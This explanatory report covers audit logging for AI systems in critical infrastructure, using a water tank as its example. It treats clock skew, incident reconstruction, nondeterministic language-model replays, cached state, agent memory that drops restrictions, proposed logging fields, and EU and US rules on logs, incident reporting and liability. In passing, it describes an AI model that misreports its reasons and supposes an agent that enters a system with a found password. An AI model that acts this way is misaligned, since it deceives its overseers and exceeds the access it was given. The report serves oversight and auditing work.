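Shah and Kathrotia exclude two cases from their design: an attacker who controls the logging program, and an operator who can rewrite the store. They also leave open how to handle actions that bypass the log and attackers who flood it with events. A plant can at least look for gaps. The waterworks could compare the setpoint in the PLC with the last logged command once a minute and log the result even when nothing has changed, so that a missing entry would show that logging had stopped.

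### When clocks disagree

An investigator usually has to combine logs from several devices, each with its own clock. A clock that gains one second a day is 90 seconds fast after three months if nothing corrects it. At the tank, that error could make a command and an alarm appear in the wrong order.

| Event (illustrative) | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcement point, 90 seconds fast, sends an inflow of 150 m³/h | 14:00:00 | 14:01:30 |
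| The control room receives a high-level alarm | 14:01:00 | 14:01:00 |

The optimiser's command to raise the inflow came a minute before a high-level alarm, but the combined log places it half a minute after, so the optimiser wrongly appears to have ignored the alarm. A hash chain does not prevent this error, because it preserves the order of entries within one log but not between two.

The PLC's own log might show the error. If the PLC stored the new setpoint at 14:00:01, a command sent at 14:01:30 could not have caused it. But the company should not rely on finding such a discrepancy. All devices should regularly set their clocks by the same time server, and each should log how far off its clock was before the correction. An investigator can then use those offsets to correct the recorded times.

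Some uncertainty about the order of events always remains. If each of two clocks may be wrong by one second, the investigator can be sure of the order only when the recorded times are more than two seconds apart. That precision is good enough for a tank, but circuit breakers in a power grid can act within hundredths of a second, so recording their actions requires much more accurate clocks.

A signed timestamp proves that an entry existed by a given time. An outside service receives the entry's hash, adds the time and signs both. This prevents anyone from inventing an entry later and backdating it. The signature does not correct a wrong time inside the entry.

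### Reconstructing an afternoon at the tank

Suppose the trip closes the tank's inlet at 14:00 on a Friday. Grant 17 allows the optimiser to set the inflow between 50 and 150 m³/h while the trip's sensor reads between 40% and 85%. In this simplified example, the enforcement point checks only the grant and its limits. The clocks agree, and the log contains eight entries.

| Entry | Time | Written by | Content (illustrative) |
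|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thu 16:20 | Enforcement point | Technician 3 switches the level check from the trip's sensor to the main gauge. Reason: cable repair |
| 2 | Fri 09:00 | Enforcement point | Optimiser requests 150 m³/h under grant 17. Value: pass. Level: pass, 70% on the main gauge. Command sent |
| 3 | Fri 09:01 | PLC | Setpoint 150, inflow 150, outflow 100 m³/h. No change until 14:00 |
| 4 | Fri 11:00 | Enforcement point | Optimiser repeats the request. Level: pass, 70% on the main gauge. Command sent |
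| 5 | Fri 13:00 | Enforcement point | Optimiser repeats the request. Level: pass, 70% on the main gauge. Command sent |
| 6 | Fri 14:00 | Trip | Own sensor at 95%. Inlet closed |
| 7 | Fri 14:01 | PLC | Setpoint 150, inflow 0, outflow 100 m³/h |
| 8 | Fri 14:10 | Enforcement point | Optimiser requests 150 m³/h. Level: pass, 70% on the main gauge. Refused because the trip is active |

The auditor first establishes the cause. For five hours the tank took in 50 m³ an hour more than it supplied, so it gained 250 m³, or 25 percentage points, but the main gauge stayed at 70%. Subtracting 25 points from the trip's reading of 95% gives 70% at 09:00, so the gauge was right at that time and stuck soon afterwards. The refused request in entry 8 supports this, because the optimiser was still receiving a reading of 70% ten minutes after the trip had closed the inlet.

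The optimiser's authority ended at 12:00, when the tank's real level reached 85%. The real level was 80% at 11:00 and 90% at 13:00, so the grant covered the first two commands but not the third.

The level check should have ended the optimiser's control at that point and handed the tank to the conventional controller, two hours before the trip had to act. It failed because it read the same stuck gauge as the optimiser. According to entry 1, a technician had switched the check to the main gauge during a cable repair, and no later entry records anyone switching it back.

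If the log had no record of configuration changes, entry 1 would be missing. The auditor could still show that the gauge stuck, that the third command exceeded the grant and that the check read the wrong instrument. But nobody could establish why it read the wrong instrument, because the other seven entries would fit three explanations. The company that installed the enforcement point might have connected it wrongly two years ago, in which case the check had read the wrong instrument for every command since. Alternatively, a technician or an attacker might have changed it the day before.

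### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator can often replay a conventional program. With the same inputs, version, settings and internal state, it gives the same output, so a different output means that the record is wrong or incomplete.

A language model's decision is harder to replay because the model chooses words partly at random. If the control-room assistant recommends 150 m³/h in 14 of 20 replays and 120 m³/h in the other six, only the saved output shows which answer the operator received. Turning the randomness off may not make the replays identical. A busy server can add numbers in a different order from an idle one, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change a word and the text that follows.

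The saved conversation can also be incomplete. To save time, a server keeps a cache, called the KV cache, of intermediate results from text the model has already processed. If the software cancels a step and deletes its text but not the cached results, the deleted text can still influence the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which these results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the text. Clearing and rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open after a cancelled step.

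The assistant at the tank might read an outdated filling procedure that the software then removes from the conversation. If the cache remained, the assistant could still follow the old procedure. An auditor who replayed the saved conversation on a fresh server would get different advice, and nothing in the text would explain the difference. The log should therefore identify the server session and cache, or state that the cloud provider does not reveal them.

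The assistant's own explanation is not enough to establish why it made a recommendation, because a language model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the assistant may misreport what it read or why it acted. Suppose it writes that it chose 150 m³/h because demand peaks at 17:00. If the auditor replays the request repeatedly without the demand forecast and the assistant recommends 150 m³/h about as often as it does with the forecast, the forecast was probably not the reason. The explanation is still worth keeping, since the operator may have relied on it and the auditor can use it to choose which input to test first.

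### Agents that work for days

The longer an agent works, the more often the software around it rewrites its memory. The software summarises old conversations to save space, stores facts in long-term memory and later merges them, and each step can lose information. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summaries kept on average only 17% of the restrictions users had set. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories preserved a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it.

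Suppose the operations manager tells a planning agent on Monday to keep the tank below 80% until technicians have replaced a weak hatch seal. By Wednesday, the software has summarised the conversation as "filling continues as planned". On Thursday, the agent requests a level of 84%, which its permissions allow. A log of commands would show the request but not that the summary had left out the manager's limit.

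Shah and Kathrotia of Google propose adding a log entry every time information moves: when the agent reads something, when the software assembles or summarises the conversation, when it writes or merges memories, and when the agent acts, undoes a step or delegates work. Each entry contains hashes of the input and output, so an investigator can trace a piece of text from a web page to a command.

The test consisted of 240 runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a forged source, a lost restriction or an approval the agent reused.

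| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to outside tools only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Proposed records, automatic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Proposed records, with a model checking for lost restrictions | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full records reduced the share of faults that could be traced to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without the approval and cache details, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison for each summary.

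The two researchers designed both the records and the faults, and the faults match the fields closely. The experiment is good evidence that these fields matter, but an investigator at a plant would probably solve fewer than 98% of cases. Results with older logs have been much poorer. On a public collection of failures involving several agents, the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

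### Logging under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
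|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively, recognise its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
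| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. A waterworks could therefore meet the duty to keep logs without recording the grant, the approver or the physical effect.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

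Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged 2027 optimiser in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect a town-run waterworks.

The Omnibus also redefined a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. An AI system that decides when to close the tank's inlet to prevent a flood clearly has one. Failure of the cost-saving optimiser could flood the neighbours if the trip also failed, even though the optimiser has no safety function. It is unclear from the text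 whether that possibility is enough to make it a safety component. A supplier could argue that it isn't, because Annex III covers only systems intended as safety components.

A waterworks should decide what to log without waiting for the classification, because the optimiser that causes the next incident may well not be high-risk under the Act.

### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery sets more specific rules. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. Machines will have to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to software that matters for their safety. Manufacturers must also enable two kinds of log, which authorities may request to check whether a machine complies.

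One log covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must remain available for five years after each upload. The other applies to machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve by itself. It records data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keeps that data for one year.

A pump unit with its own drive and controls could count as machinery, but a whole waterworks probably would not. For the tank, these rules would mainly affect what the company can demand from the maker of its pumps.

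Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements for logging and incident reporting, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, though the regulation's basic safety requirements already cover machines that use AI.

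### Grid rules in North America

CIP-007, one of the NERC CIP standards for North American grid operators, requires operators to log events such as successful and failed logins and malware on their more important systems, and in many cases to keep the logs for 90 days. CIP-010, another of the standards, requires them to authorise and document software changes on those systems.

CIP-007 and CIP-010 are meant to guard against intruders and unauthorised changes. If an AI system discharged a grid battery at the wrong moment, a log that meets CIP-007 might show that the system's account logged in correctly, but it would not have to contain the readings, the model's output or the reason the command passed its checks. CIP-010 would probably help more if someone had recently installed a new version of the AI software. But it does not mention model files, so the company has to decide whether retraining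 the model counts as a software change.

The retention periods in all these rules vary widely.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-007 | Security events on more important grid systems | 90 days | In force |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | From December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety decisions of self-evolving machines | One year | From January 2027 |
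| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions and uploads of safety software | Five years | From January 2027 |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Records on reported incidents | Two years | Not in force |

Morrison's draft sets no retention period, but a company that follows it has to declare one and keep each human approval at least as long as the record that refers to it. Six months may be enough for a setpoint that affects a tank for an afternoon. It is too short for control logic written by an AI agent, because a faulty line of code may first move a valve years after it was written. The company should keep those records for as long as the program stays in the PLC, and for some time after.

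### Reporting an event with no attacker

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) contains the proposed rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) quotes an estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and adds that they would have to keep records on reported incidents for two years.

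The duty has not begun. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review as of 11 November. The final text is not public, so only the proposal shows what the rule might cover.

The proposed definition, quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), describes an incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority, an information system" or the information on it. It also has to be substantial, for example because it seriously affects safety or disrupts operations.

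The Friday event at the tank probably falls outside this definition. A gauge stuck, a technician with a valid account forgot to reverse a change, and the optimiser sent commands through its normal path. Its third command exceeded the grant, but it is doubtful that breaching a company's internal permission means someone acted "without lawful authority". The answer might differ if an agent had used a password it found to enter a system that nobody had opened to it. The definition does not mention an attacker, so a break-in by an agent acting on its own initiative could arguably qualify.

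Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) notes that the definition covers only actual effects, not potential ones. The trip prevented the tank from overflowing, so even if an intruder had been involved, the company might argue that a closed inlet and a few hours on stored water were not substantial enough to report. Regulators would then hear little about near misses, which could have warned other plants with the same optimiser.

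According to MeriTalk, CISA's new voluntary reporting form, in use since 9 November, has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A company could describe an AI failure on the form, but it would not fit any of these categories well. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, also voluntary, cover agents that act without instructions.

Other rules depend less on the cause. NERC's definition of a cyber security incident includes a "suspicious event" that disrupts an important grid system, so a grid company might have to report an AI failure before it knew whether an attacker was involved. A separate NERC standard, EOP-004, requires reports of large losses of electricity supply. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm and includes malfunctions. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider of an AI system that counts as a safety component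 will generally have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not an attacker was involved.

### Operator, integrator or supplier

The reconstruction of the Friday event shows what happened but not who should be held liable. The technician forgot to switch the level check back. The integrator, the company that connected the optimiser to the plant, had built an enforcement point that let one person make such a change alone. The supplier had sold a model that accepted a constant level during five hours of surplus inflow. The operations manager had signed a grant that relied on the level check without asking for an alarm if someone altered it. A court could find fault with any of them, and Shah and Kathrotia stress that tracing a technical failure is different from assigning legal responsibility.

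The roles can also change. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. If the waterworks bought the optimiser to save electricity and later used it to decide when to close the inlet to prevent a flood, it would become responsible for logging and documentation in software it did not write. The original supplier generally has to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. An integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider, but it is often hard to tell whether new settings, additional training or a different prompt count as a substantial modification.

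The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some people harmed by an incident. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A neighbour with a flooded cellar could claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective optimiser. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume the product was defective. The waterworks cannot use the directive to recover its own business losses, so recovering those depends mostly on its contracts and national law.

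Better records may not resolve every dispute. Shah and Kathrotia cite a theoretical analysis of teams in which people and AI agents keep reacting to each other. Once their combined autonomy passes a threshold, no rule for assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic requirements at once, and only limiting autonomy, not more auditing, changes that. The result comes from a mathematical model and does not bind any court, but the situation it describes is realistic. For example, an operator might raise the target level because the optimiser has been filling too slowly, while the optimiser fills more slowly because the target keeps changing.

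CISA and its partners recommend defining everyone's responsibilities in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. At the tank, the contracts could make the integrator responsible for the checks in the enforcement point, the supplier for the model's behaviour within its tested range, and the waterworks for the instruments, grants and staff.

The contracts also have to specify who holds the evidence. The supplier may have the only copy of the model's inputs and outputs, while the waterworks has the PLC's log and the integrator has the original configuration. Each has a reason to delay sharing records that make it look bad. The waterworks could require the others to send it a hash of their latest entries every day and hand over the full records within five working days of an incident.
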